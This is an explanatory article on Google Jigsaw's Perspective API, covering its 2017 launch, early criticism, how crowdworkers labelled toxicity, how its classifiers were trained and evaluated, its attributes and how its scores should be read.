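# Google Jigsaw's Perspective API: its launch, its design and how its toxicity model works

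## What Perspective is and how it was launched in February 2017

Perspective API is a free web service that scores written comments for "toxicity". Its makers call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw, a small technology unit of Google and its parent company Alphabet, launched the service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team on 23 February 2017. It will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

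An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that lets one program send requests to another and get results back. A website's software sends Perspective a piece of text and the names of the properties to score, which Jigsaw calls attributes, and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Perspective has no moderation screen of its own, and the people who run the website decide what to do with the scores.

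### Scores, thresholds and errors

The score comes from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. People labelled a large number of comments, and a training procedure adjusted the classifier until its outputs came close to their labels. The classifier then applies the patterns it learned to unlabelled comments. CJ Adams, Perspective's product manager, warned in *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, a Community Signal interview from about early 2019, that such a system is only "as smart or as dumb as what it learns from".

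To act on a score, a site needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic. Suppose ten comments arrive and four of them are toxic. The model gives the toxic ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and the harmless ones 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Comments flagged | Toxic ones among them | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
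| 0.35 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

A false positive is a harmless comment that the site flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the site flags. Here, the site flags every toxic comment at the lower threshold, but half of the comments it flags are harmless.

Engineers also use a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUC (short for "area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The ten comments make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Even with a good AUC, a site has to weigh missed abuse against silenced commenters when it sets its threshold. Most sites chose to miss some abuse. Adams told Community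 Signal that they typically acted only on scores above 0.85 or 0.95.

### From Google Ideas to Conversation AI

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a "think/do tank" under Jared Cohen, who had worked at the US State Department. It took its present name in 2016, with a mandate to apply technology to problems such as violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews and published documents, traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by Gamergate. This wave of online harassment began in 2014 and was aimed mainly at women in the video game world.

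The staff came away from that meeting with the idea that harassment silences people, so moderation could let more people speak. They also had an encouraging precedent in the online game League of Legends, where 92% of players reportedly changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks. Human moderators could moderate well but could not keep up with the volume, and machine learning seemed like the way to help them handle more of it.

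The research effort that followed was called Conversation AI. Adams says it began in 2015, and Jigsaw made it public in September 2016. Conversation AI's web page lists the Counter Abuse Technology team as co-founder of the research, and Jigsaw (2021) says the team helped develop the models, but neither source gives more detail on how the work was divided. Cohen's launch announcement mentions only "Google and Jigsaw".

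The most valuable outside partner was The New York Times, which announced its collaboration with Jigsaw on 20 September 2016 (Poynter, 2016). Few others could match the newspaper's archive of about 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, on which its own moderators had already ruled. According to Rieder and Skop, those rulings were used to train a separate family of models that imitate the Times's moderators, while the public toxicity model was trained instead on the judgements of paid crowdworkers.

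### The launch of 23 February 2017

Cohen announced Perspective in Google's blog post *When computers learn to swear* and described it as "an early-stage technology". Perspective offered one main model, for toxicity, and only in English. The model scored a comment by how similar it was to comments people had called toxic, having learned from "hundreds of thousands" of labelled examples. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (2017), relying on a report in Wired, put the number in the millions. The larger figure may include everything that partners supplied, not just the comments that people labelled.

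Cohen promised that within a year there would be models for other languages and models that could pick out comments that were off-topic or had no substance. Four organisations were already trying the tool. The Times and Wikipedia had worked with Jigsaw for months, while The Guardian and The Economist had joined more recently. The Economist planned to start with a few of its blogs.

Jigsaw also put up a demonstration website with a slider that revealed more or less toxic comments on a topic such as climate change. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) reported that "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" ranked high, "Over-hyped nonsense" landed in the middle, and "Climate changes naturally" ranked low. Nieman Lab pointed out that the model rated the manner of the comments, not whether they were true. Visitors could also type their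 own sentences into a box and see a score. Adams later conceded that many people took the box for the product itself.

### What Jigsaw wanted people to do with it

In his post, Cohen described three uses for Perspective. A publisher could flag comments for its moderators to review, show commenters the likely effect of their words while they were still typing, or let readers sort comments by toxicity. Jigsaw later built the third idea into Tune, a browser plug-in with a dial for filtering comments on sites such as YouTube and Reddit.

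Some figures support the second use, though they come from Jigsaw. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after a warning, but a change is not always an improvement. In a study by the commenting company OpenWeb, 44.7% of the people who edited their language removed or replaced offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. Jigsaw does not explain in its summary what the others, nearly half, changed.

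Jigsaw advised against two other uses. One was fully automated moderation, because the models would always make some mistakes. The other was "character judgment", which means combining a person's scores into a profile. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw objected to this on privacy grounds.

The advice against automation was not binding, and Jigsaw itself was not strict about it. In its 2021 press release, Jigsaw presented the gaming platform FACEIT as a success. FACEIT used toxicity scores to warn or ban players, and a human moderator got involved only if the player appealed.

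### Objections at the launch

On launch day, the technology blogger Lauren Weinstein urged websites not to use Perspective live. In *Don't (For Now) Use Google's New "Perspective" Comment Filtering Tool*, Weinstein (2017) argued that hiding an innocent comment does much more harm than letting a toxic one through, and that "lazy" sites would accept the scores without question, resulting in a kind of censorship by algorithm. Weinstein's main evidence was having to restore legitimate comments every day that Google's filters had hidden on Google+, the company's social network. That was a different system, so it tells us little about Perspective's error rate, but the worry about lazy sites does not depend on this evidence.

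Other critics doubted that such a model could handle context. A month before the launch, Roberts (2017), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Silence Internet Trolls?*, gave "Life's a bitch" as a harmless phrase that the system might misjudge, and quoted the former Google engineer David Auerbach, who said that machine learning could grasp style but not context or emotion. When the demonstration opened, Roberts (2017), in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, typed in the phrase and got a very high score, while "Nice work, libtard" got 4%.

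Auerbach tested a longer list of phrases, which Quartz published the next day in *Alphabet's hate-fighting AI doesn't understand hate yet*. "Garbage truck" scored 78%, "drop dead" only 40%, and a profane but affectionate birthday greeting 93%. Quartz also reported that "racism is bad" scored 60% and "racism is good" 35%. The scores seemed to depend on individual words and very little on how a sentence combined them.

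The practical effect of these errors depended on the threshold a site chose. A site that acted only on scores above 0.9 would have let the garbage truck comment through but stopped the birthday greeting. It would also have let "drop dead" through. A high threshold keeps many harmless comments from being flagged, but it doesn't help catch abuse that the model fails to recognise.

Jigsaw's staff did not dispute the mistakes. They called the software an "alpha", an experimental version not ready for wide deployment, and Adams told Quartz that it could recognise only the kinds of abuse in its first training data. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's chief research scientist, said that the aim was a tool good enough that decent commenters would no longer be reluctant to join in, rather than a perfectly accurate one. Above all, they wanted a person to make moderation decisions. Conversation AI's page recommends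 using the scores to help moderators, readers and authors, but advises against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

Cohen responded to the charge of censorship by saying that "the default position right now is actually censorship", since so many publishers had closed their comment sections. That is a fair answer for a site choosing between Perspective and no comments, but it doesn't address the concern of commenters on a site that already had open comments and then added a filter.

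### Access, quotas and data

Perspective was free from the start, but developers had to apply for access. AFP's *Google rolls out AI tool to combat online trolls* (2017) reported that Google was offering it to media groups, including social media sites. Anyone could apply, but Poynter (2017) reported in June that it was still open only to "a select group of publishers".

Getting access later became a routine procedure, described in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. Developers create a project in Google Cloud, the company's hosting service, and request access. A confirming email should arrive within an hour. They then switch the API on and generate a key, a string of characters that identifies their project. The key lets them send an AnalyzeComment request containing the text and the attributes they want. Each request is limited to 3,000 bytes, according to the manual for the *peRspective*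 package, which is used to access the service from the R programming language.

Each project also had a quota. Adams told Community Signal that anyone could send up to 10 queries a second for free. The default may have fallen over the years, as *Perspective API* in the Matrix DB API directory later listed one query a second for new projects. That listing deserves less trust because it is unofficial and has machine-written code samples. The official guide on the Perspective API website gives no number for the quota but says developers could apply for a higher one.

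Google stored the comments that sites submitted unless the developer set a flag named doNotStore. According to Google's description of the API, this flag deletes the comments once the scores are returned. A second method, SuggestCommentScore, let users send in the score they thought a comment should have had. These corrections did not change the model directly, and Adams said that people checked them first. This was a wise precaution, because soon after the launch, users of the message board 4chan flooded the demonstration with abuse and false answers to try to corrupt it.

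Rieder and Skop argue that users give their data and the record of how they use the service in exchange for free access. Ordinary use supplied Google with new comments, and willing sites also sent corrections. Dixon told them that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", because otherwise everyone might move to closed platforms. Adams gives a more charitable account, in which Jigsaw had no mandate to earn revenue and judged itself by whether conversations improved.

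The two accounts are compatible. The doNotStore flag let any site opt out of the arrangement, but it gave no such choice to the commenters whose words the site was sending. Rieder and Skop also see a benefit in the arrangement, because SuggestCommentScore gave outsiders a deliberate way to influence the model. The large social media platforms did not offer this for their own hidden systems.

### What the New York Times got out of it

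Before Perspective, the Times's moderators read every comment before it appeared, about 11,000 a day, so the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. The Times and Jigsaw built Moderator, a tool that sorts incoming comments by how likely the paper's staff would be to reject them.

Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017) described how the staff used it. Moderators would look at the mistakes in a doubtful range, for example among comments with a 17 to 20% likelihood of rejection. If they found those mistakes acceptable, they could set a rule that approved everything from 0 to 20% without further reading. They could also keep moderating some sections of the paper entirely by hand. Because the rule automated approval, the typical error was letting a bad comment through rather than removing a good one.

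On 13 June 2017 the Times began to open about a quarter of its articles to comments, and it aimed for 80% by the end of the year. In May 2018 Adams (2018) reported in the *New York Times* that the paper had tripled the number of articles open to comments and now allowed them on all the top stories on its homepage. Tripling from 10% gives roughly 30%, far below the 80% target. A Times editor whom Jigsaw quoted in 2021 put the increase at "about a third" but gave no starting date, so the two figures probably use different baselines.

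## How toxicity was defined, labelled and learned in the first models

### The definition and the raters' instructions

Perspective API's public definition of toxicity, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, combines a judgement of a comment's tone with a prediction that it will make someone leave the discussion. A reader can judge the tone from the words alone, but whether someone leaves depends on who is reading, since a jibe that drives one person away may draw another in.

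The people who labelled the training data worked from a different wording. Jigsaw's published instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave the discussion or stop sharing their views. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that this "or" lets a rater label a comment toxic for its tone alone or its expected effect alone.

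Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude, 50 would make someone leave the discussion, and 30 fall in both groups. Under the public definition, only those 30 are toxic. Under the instructions, 100 + 50 − 30 = 120 are toxic, including 70 rude comments that would drive nobody away. A model trained on such labels cannot separate rudeness from its effect. Its score is also a poor predictor of whether anyone will leave, because the raters only guessed at that and nobody checked their guesses.

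Google's public launch post also used "or", describing comments that people had called toxic "or" likely to make someone leave. Jigsaw later published labels for Civil Comments, an archive of about 2 million comments from news sites, and the definition given to those raters required both the tone and the effect. The criticism by Hartmann and colleagues therefore applies to the early instructions but not to every dataset that Jigsaw produced. It is unknown how far the wording changed the labels, and finding out would require testing both versions on the same comments.

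### The rating task

Jigsaw hired its raters through Crowdflower, a platform that distributes small paid tasks to online workers. According to Rieder and Skop, the workers first had to pass a test on comments with known answers, and the instructions gave them eight examples. They then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", with an option in between for comments that were hard to judge. They also answered yes-or-no questions about five narrower properties: profanity or obscenity, sexually explicit content, attacks on someone's identity, insults and threats. At least ten workers rated each comment.

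The scale for rating toxicity varied. An archived copy of Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public release of more than 100,000 rated comments, also contrasts toxic contributions with healthy ones. A rater might hesitate to call a dull comment healthy even though it is clearly "not toxic", so ratings on a toxic-to-healthy scale are not quite interchangeable with ratings on a scale that uses "not toxic" instead.

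There was good reason to use so many raters, because pooling their answers evens out some individual differences. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some disagreement on 85% of the comments in its survey. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared single raters in Civil Comments with the majority of the other raters. Where the majority saw no toxicity, a single rater still flagged 6% of the comments that contained no "you" and 10% of those with four or more second-person words.

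The workers saw each comment alone, without the message it was replying to. This kept the task short and matched the way Perspective would later receive its text, but it probably also made the workers miss some abuse. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. For example, a rater who sees only "Same to you" can't tell whether it is a harmless reply to a birthday wish or a hostile reply to an insult.

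### Labelling personal attacks on Wikipedia

The most detailed account of the method is *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), which describes training a classifier to find personal attacks on Wikipedia. Ellery Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw. Their classifier was a forerunner of Perspective's production toxicity model.

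The researchers extracted 63 million comments from the pages where English Wikipedia's editors talk to each other, and asked Crowdflower workers whether each comment in a small subset contained "a personal attack or harassment". They chose this question by testing several phrasings on 1,000 comments and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but the question people answer most consistently may not be the one that best captures the harm.

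In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters labelled only 0.9% as attacks, or about 340 comments, which was too few to train a good classifier. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia's administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9%, or about 13,200, were attacks. Roughly 97% of the attacks in the data therefore came from blocked users, so kinds of attack that rarely led to a block would have been rare in the training data.

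Workers had to answer at least 70% of the test questions correctly, which excluded the worst 2% or so. Further test questions made up a tenth of the later work. Ten or more workers rated each comment, and the researchers measured how well they agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers' alpha was 0.45, so they disagreed 55% as often as chance would predict. For example, if a tenth of all ratings were "attack", two ratings picked at random would differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, while two ratings of the same comment would differ about 10% of the time. Wulczyn and colleagues considered this level of agreement in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour, though it still leaves many comments without a clear answer.

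### How the classifier learned

The classifier used only the text of a comment, not its author or the surrounding discussion. It first broke the text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The three-character runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". The misspelling "idiiot" still contains two of them, whereas a system that recognises only whole words would treat it as a new word. The researchers tried runs of one or two words and runs of one to five characters.

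They then compared two kinds of model. Logistic regression gives each n-gram a weight, adds up the weights of those in the comment and converts the sum into a probability. A multi-layer perceptron is a simple neural network, which can also learn that certain n-grams matter more in combination. In both cases, training means adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. The loss here was cross-entropy:

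H(y, ŷ) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log(ŷᵢ)

The sum runs over the two classes, "not an attack" and "attack". For each class i, yᵢ is the target and ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability.

The researchers also had to choose a target. Suppose that 7 of 10 raters call a comment an attack. The usual approach is to take the majority's answer as the truth, which gives the target [0, 1]. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the share of raters who chose each answer, which gives [0.3, 0.7]. The choice changes which score the training rewards:

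| Model's score for "attack" | Loss with target [0, 1] | Loss with target [0.3, 0.7] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

When seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, the loss with the majority label keeps falling as the score approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even though the raters disagreed, and treats the comment the same as one that all ten called an attack. With the distribution of ratings as the label, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7.

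The choice of training labels also changes what the score means. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would call the comment an attack, while a model trained on distributions estimates the share of raters who would. The share recorded in the training data is also an estimate, because another ten raters might have split differently. If 70% of all possible raters would call a comment an attack, a random group of ten would include six to eight of them only about 70% of the time.

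### What the label distributions improved

Wulczyn and colleagues trained all eight combinations of model, n-gram and label. They measured AUC against the majority's verdict, and used Spearman correlation to compare the order of the scores with the order of the raters' shares. Both figures are multiplied by 100 here, so 100 is perfect.

| Model | N-grams | Label | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
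| Logistic regression | Words | Majority | 94.62 | 53.16 |
| Logistic regression | Words | Distribution | 95.55 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | Majority | 96.18 | 59.20 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | Distribution | 96.24 | 66.68 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Words | Majority | 95.25 | 56.11 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Words | Distribution | 96.15 | 66.33 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Characters | Majority | 95.90 | 58.77 |
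| Multi-layer perceptron | Characters | Distribution | 96.59 | 68.17 |

Training on distributions raised the Spearman correlation by 7 to 12 points, as expected, because the other models were not trained on the shares that this measure compares. More interestingly, it also improved AUC in all four comparisons, so information about the minority helped the model predict the majority. The AUC gains were small, though, all below one point and only 0.06 in one case. All of these figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned each model's settings on the same comments they used for this comparison.

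They then compared the classifier with people. They collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 comments and randomly split each comment's ratings into two groups of ten. They treated one group as the truth, then measured how well it was predicted by one to ten ratings from the other group and by the best logistic regression model.

| Predictor | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 88.54 | 53.58 |
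| 3 raters | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 raters | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 raters | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Model | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The model beat three pooled raters on both measures and matched five on AUC, though Wulczyn and colleagues claimed only that it was as good as three. Even this comparison favours the model somewhat, because three yes-or-no answers can produce only four different scores, while the model can rank comments much more finely.

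The test also counted the crowd's opinion as the truth. It shows that the model could replace additional Crowdflower workers, but Wikipedia's own editors might have judged some comments differently. Wulczyn and colleagues, who asked in their conclusion "who defines the truth", acknowledged this as perhaps their biggest problem. They had 4,053 raters and knew little about them.

### The first production models

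Perspective's early production models kept the general approach but represented text differently. Rieder and Skop report that these models used GloVe, an open-source method that turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. GloVe derives these vectors from which words appear near each other in a very large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A model trained on many toxic comments containing "idiot" can then associate "moron" with toxicity, even if "moron" was rare in its training data.

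The sequence of vectors went into a neural network built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. According to the manual for the *peRspective* package, it was a convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides small filters along the comment, each covering a few neighbouring words at a time. Training tunes each filter to certain kinds of phrase, and the network combines the filters' outputs into a score.

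This design can use word order within a short phrase, which a count of single words can't. But it handles deliberate misspellings less well than the Wikipedia classifier, whose character n-grams still match fragments of the original word, because a misspelling has no useful word vector unless it is common. Jigsaw returned to processing text in units smaller than words when it adopted Charformer in December 2021.

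The production models had no more context than the raters did. The API had a field for context, but Rieder and Skop found in 2021 that the models did not use it. The training target seems to have been the distribution of raters' labels, as in the Wikipedia work. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Jigsaw, describe the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" as the value they use for training in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), and treat it as comparable with Perspective's scores. Outsiders can't check the full training data because, according to Conversation AI, it included comments whose contributors did not want them made public.

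### Does toxicity make people leave?

Jigsaw's case for the second half of its definition rested on surveys. Google's launch post reported that 72% of American internet users had witnessed harassment online and almost a third censored themselves for fear of retribution, figures that The Brussels Times' *Google's bid to tackle toxic comments and improve the conversation online* traces to the Data & Society Research Institute. Jigsaw also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. The survey closest to the definition is one by the Wikimedia Foundation, cited by Wulczyn and colleagues, in which 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they took less part in the project where it happened.

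These figures are self-reported and concern harassment, which is narrower and usually nastier than a rude or unreasonable comment. Most of them are also about people deciding not to post, and those people may well keep reading.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested the effect of hiding toxic text. In 2022 they recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them and left the others' pages unchanged. It scored English text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on labels that Jigsaw had released, and hid everything that scored above 0.3. The experiment ran for six weeks.

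People who saw less toxicity spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes less a day, the opposite of what would be expected if toxicity drove people away. An index of engagement across the three sites also fell slightly. They spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments.

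Topic changes do not seem to explain the result, since the mix of subjects in people's feeds stayed much the same. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) also reports that users who saw fewer toxic posts used the platform less, but its intervention also made the content more diverse, so it is weaker evidence about toxicity itself.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that toxic comments drive away the average reader. It provides much less evidence about the people Jigsaw set out to protect. The participants were active users of social media, so the sample excluded anyone whom abuse had already driven off. The researchers also did not separate out the targets of abuse, who may react very differently from onlookers. Spending more time on a site doesn't prove that people enjoy it more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found some signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts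 than neutral ones, even though toxic posts made them more likely to click.

The definition therefore depends on who "someone" is. Almost any harsh comment would make some person leave, but if "someone" means a typical reader, the experiment suggests that most toxic comments would not make that reader leave. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw treated a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text.

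### How the raters' identity changes the labels

People also differ in how they judge tone. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. Five raters from each group labelled every comment, producing 382,500 sets of answers.

On average the groups differed little. A control rater's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times an LGBTQ rater's, and the gap between the control and African American groups was small enough to be chance. The differences were larger for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.820 times those of the LGBTQ group and 0.714 times those of the African American group. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to call a comment an insult.

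The groups disagreed more on individual comments than these averages suggest, in both directions. On about 12% of the comments, a specialised group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. With five raters in a group, some gaps of this size would occur by chance. But the disagreement was not just noise, because 71% of these comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly.

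Some of the most extreme cases show why the two groups of raters may have disagreed. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. Perspective gave it 0.5. All the LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, found toxicity in a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Perspective gave that comment 0.74, which was closer to the LGBTQ raters' judgement, although Goyal and colleagues say its scores were closer to the control group's for most comments.

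They also trained a separate model on each group's labels and compared the three with Perspective. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.792, against 0.746 for the control group's model and 0.709 for the African American group's. Perspective had 0.664, despite far more training data. Even the control group's model did better than Perspective, so the raters' identity can't explain all of the gap. On comments from Civil Comments, Perspective had the highest AUC, 0.974, and the LGBTQ group's model had the lowest, 0.869. The labels in that test came from the general crowd, so a model that had learned to rate comments differently from the crowd would score lower.

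## The attributes and what a score means

### The main attributes

TOXICITY is Perspective's main attribute, and Perspective API names six others alongside it.

| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TOXICITY | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave the discussion |
| SEVERE_TOXICITY | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments that are very likely to make someone leave or stop sharing their views |
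| IDENTITY_ATTACK | Negative or hateful comments that target someone for their identity |
| INSULT | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group |
| PROFANITY | Swearing and other obscene language |
| THREAT | Comments that express a wish to hurt a person or group |
| SEXUALLY_EXPLICIT | Lewd content, such as references to sexual acts or body parts |

The attribute scores don't add up to a fixed total. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for never explaining how the narrower attributes relate to toxicity or whether they cover all of it. INSULT, for example, is not simply a part of TOXICITY. In the guide to the R package *peRspective* (Votta, 2019), a comment saying the writer would rather watch paint dry scored 0.44 for INSULT and 0.35 for TOXICITY.

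People also agree less about what kind of toxicity a comment contains than about whether it is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Deepak Kumar and colleagues had five people rate each comment and tick categories such as insult, threat and identity attack. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they ticked exactly the same categories only 0.4% of the time. An exact match is a strict test, but agreement was also low after correcting for chance, with the median group scoring a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement.

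### SEVERE_TOXICITY and friendly swearing

SEVERE_TOXICITY came from the same crowdworkers' ratings as TOXICITY. According to the manual for *peRspective*, Jigsaw used the same kind of neural network for both, but trained the severe model to recognise comments that raters had called "very toxic".

If three of ten raters call a friendly comment with a swear word "toxic" and none call it "very toxic", the share is 30% for TOXICITY and zero for SEVERE_TOXICITY. A vicious comment that three raters call "toxic" and seven call "very toxic" has shares of 100% and 70%. The SEVERE_TOXICITY model is therefore trained on few examples that link friendly swearing to a high score.

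The standard model makes this mistake often. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every participant who rated the comment in a study by Kumar and colleagues found it not at all toxic. The forum software company Discourse says in the notes for its Perspective plug-in that, at the default thresholds, the standard model would flag "I f*****g love you man" but the severe model would not.

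The severe model also gives lower scores to comments that are not friendly at all, as these results from the *peRspective* guide show:

| Comment | TOXICITY | SEVERE_TOXICITY |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a text "dumb and childish" and swears at its author | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Calls another commenter "just an idiot" | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| "What the hell is going on?" | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| "Please. I don't get it. Explain it again" | 0.07 | 0.03 |

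A site that switches to SEVERE_TOXICITY and keeps a threshold of 0.8 would stop flagging the "idiot" comment. Discourse suggests 0.7 as a reasonable lower threshold for the severe model.

### The New York Times attributes

Eight experimental attributes, available only in English, came from tags that the New York Times's moderators had given to comments. Seven of them describe something about the comment:

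- ATTACK_ON_AUTHOR: an attack on the author of the article or post
- ATTACK_ON_COMMENTER: an attack on another commenter
- INCOHERENT: a comment that is hard to understand
- INFLAMMATORY: a comment meant to provoke
- OBSCENE: vulgar language
- SPAM: unwanted advertising
- UNSUBSTANTIAL: a trivial or very short comment

The eighth, LIKELY_TO_REJECT, predicts whether the Times's moderators would reject the comment. They might reject a comment for abuse, but also for being spam or having no substance, so a polite comment can get a high score. The score also depends on one newspaper's rules, and a site with looser rules would publish some of what the Times rejects. The *peRspective* guide gives this reliance on a single source as the reason all eight remained experimental.

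### A request and its response

A developer sends a comment to Perspective as a short piece of structured text. This request asks for one attribute:

```
{
  "comment": {"text": "You are an idiot. Thanks for the link."},
  "languages": ["en"],
  "requestedAttributes": {"TOXICITY": {}},
  "spanAnnotations": true
}
```

If the developer doesn't specify a language, Perspective tries to detect it, and returns an error if detection fails or the detected language isn't supported. Detection can go wrong with short texts. In one of the *peRspective* guide's examples, the nonsense phrase "Hippi Hoppo" produced an error because the service identified it as Japanese written in Latin letters.

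The response has the following form, shown here with invented scores:

```
{
  "attributeScores": {
    "TOXICITY": {
      "summaryScore": {"value": 0.80, "type": "PROBABILITY"},
      "spanScores": [
        {"begin": 0, "end": 17,
         "score": {"value": 0.92, "type": "PROBABILITY"}},
        {"begin": 18, "end": 38,
         "score": {"value": 0.03, "type": "PROBABILITY"}}
      ]
    }
  },
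  "languages": ["en"]
}
```

The summary score applies to the whole comment, and most sites compare it with their threshold. Span scores apply to parts of the comment. With the "spanAnnotations" line in the request, the API returns them if the model can provide them. "Begin" and "end" give each part's position in characters, counting from zero, and "end" is the position just after the part's last character. Here 0 to 17 covers "You are an idiot.", so a moderation tool could highlight that sentence. Google's definition of the API gives no formula linking the span scores to the summary score, so a developer can't assume that the summary is their average.

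Perspective may score only the start of a long comment. The documented limit is 3,000 bytes, but Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings, report that the system scored only the first 501 characters and that the documentation didn't mention this. Plain English text uses one byte per character, so about five-sixths of the longest permitted comment would have no effect on its score. A commenter could therefore avoid a high score by putting abuse after the first 501 characters.

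### The official reading of a score

Jigsaw's documentation describes the score as a probability. In its example, a comment such as "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 for TOXICITY, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". A user quoted this passage on a GitHub page of Unitary, the company behind Detoxify.

On this reading, the score measures how likely a reader is to call the comment toxic, not how bad the comment is. A mild insult and a death threat can both score 0.95 if nearly everyone would call them toxic. A score of 0.5 means that half of readers would call the comment toxic, not that it is half as toxic as one that scores 1.

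The official reading fits how Jigsaw seems to have trained the models, with the share of raters as the target. But in its definition of the API, Google describes the same score as the "level of confidence in the attribute label", which is a different quantity. A model could be almost certain that 60% of readers would call a comment toxic, in which case the share would be 0.6 and the confidence close to 1.

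### Why 0.8 rarely means eight readers in ten

Jigsaw also adjusted the scores after training. According to its 2017 release notes, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it normalised them on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, add that Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with new values without reversing their order. They understood the main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever Jigsaw replaced the model.

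Real comment sections rarely have an even split. If the score s is the probability that a comment is toxic in an evenly split set, and a site's actual share of toxic comments is p, the odds on that site are:

odds = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

For a score of 0.8, the first part is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If 10% of the site's comments are toxic, the second part is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.44 to 1, or a 31% probability that the comment is toxic.

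| Score | Half the comments are toxic | 10% are toxic | 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

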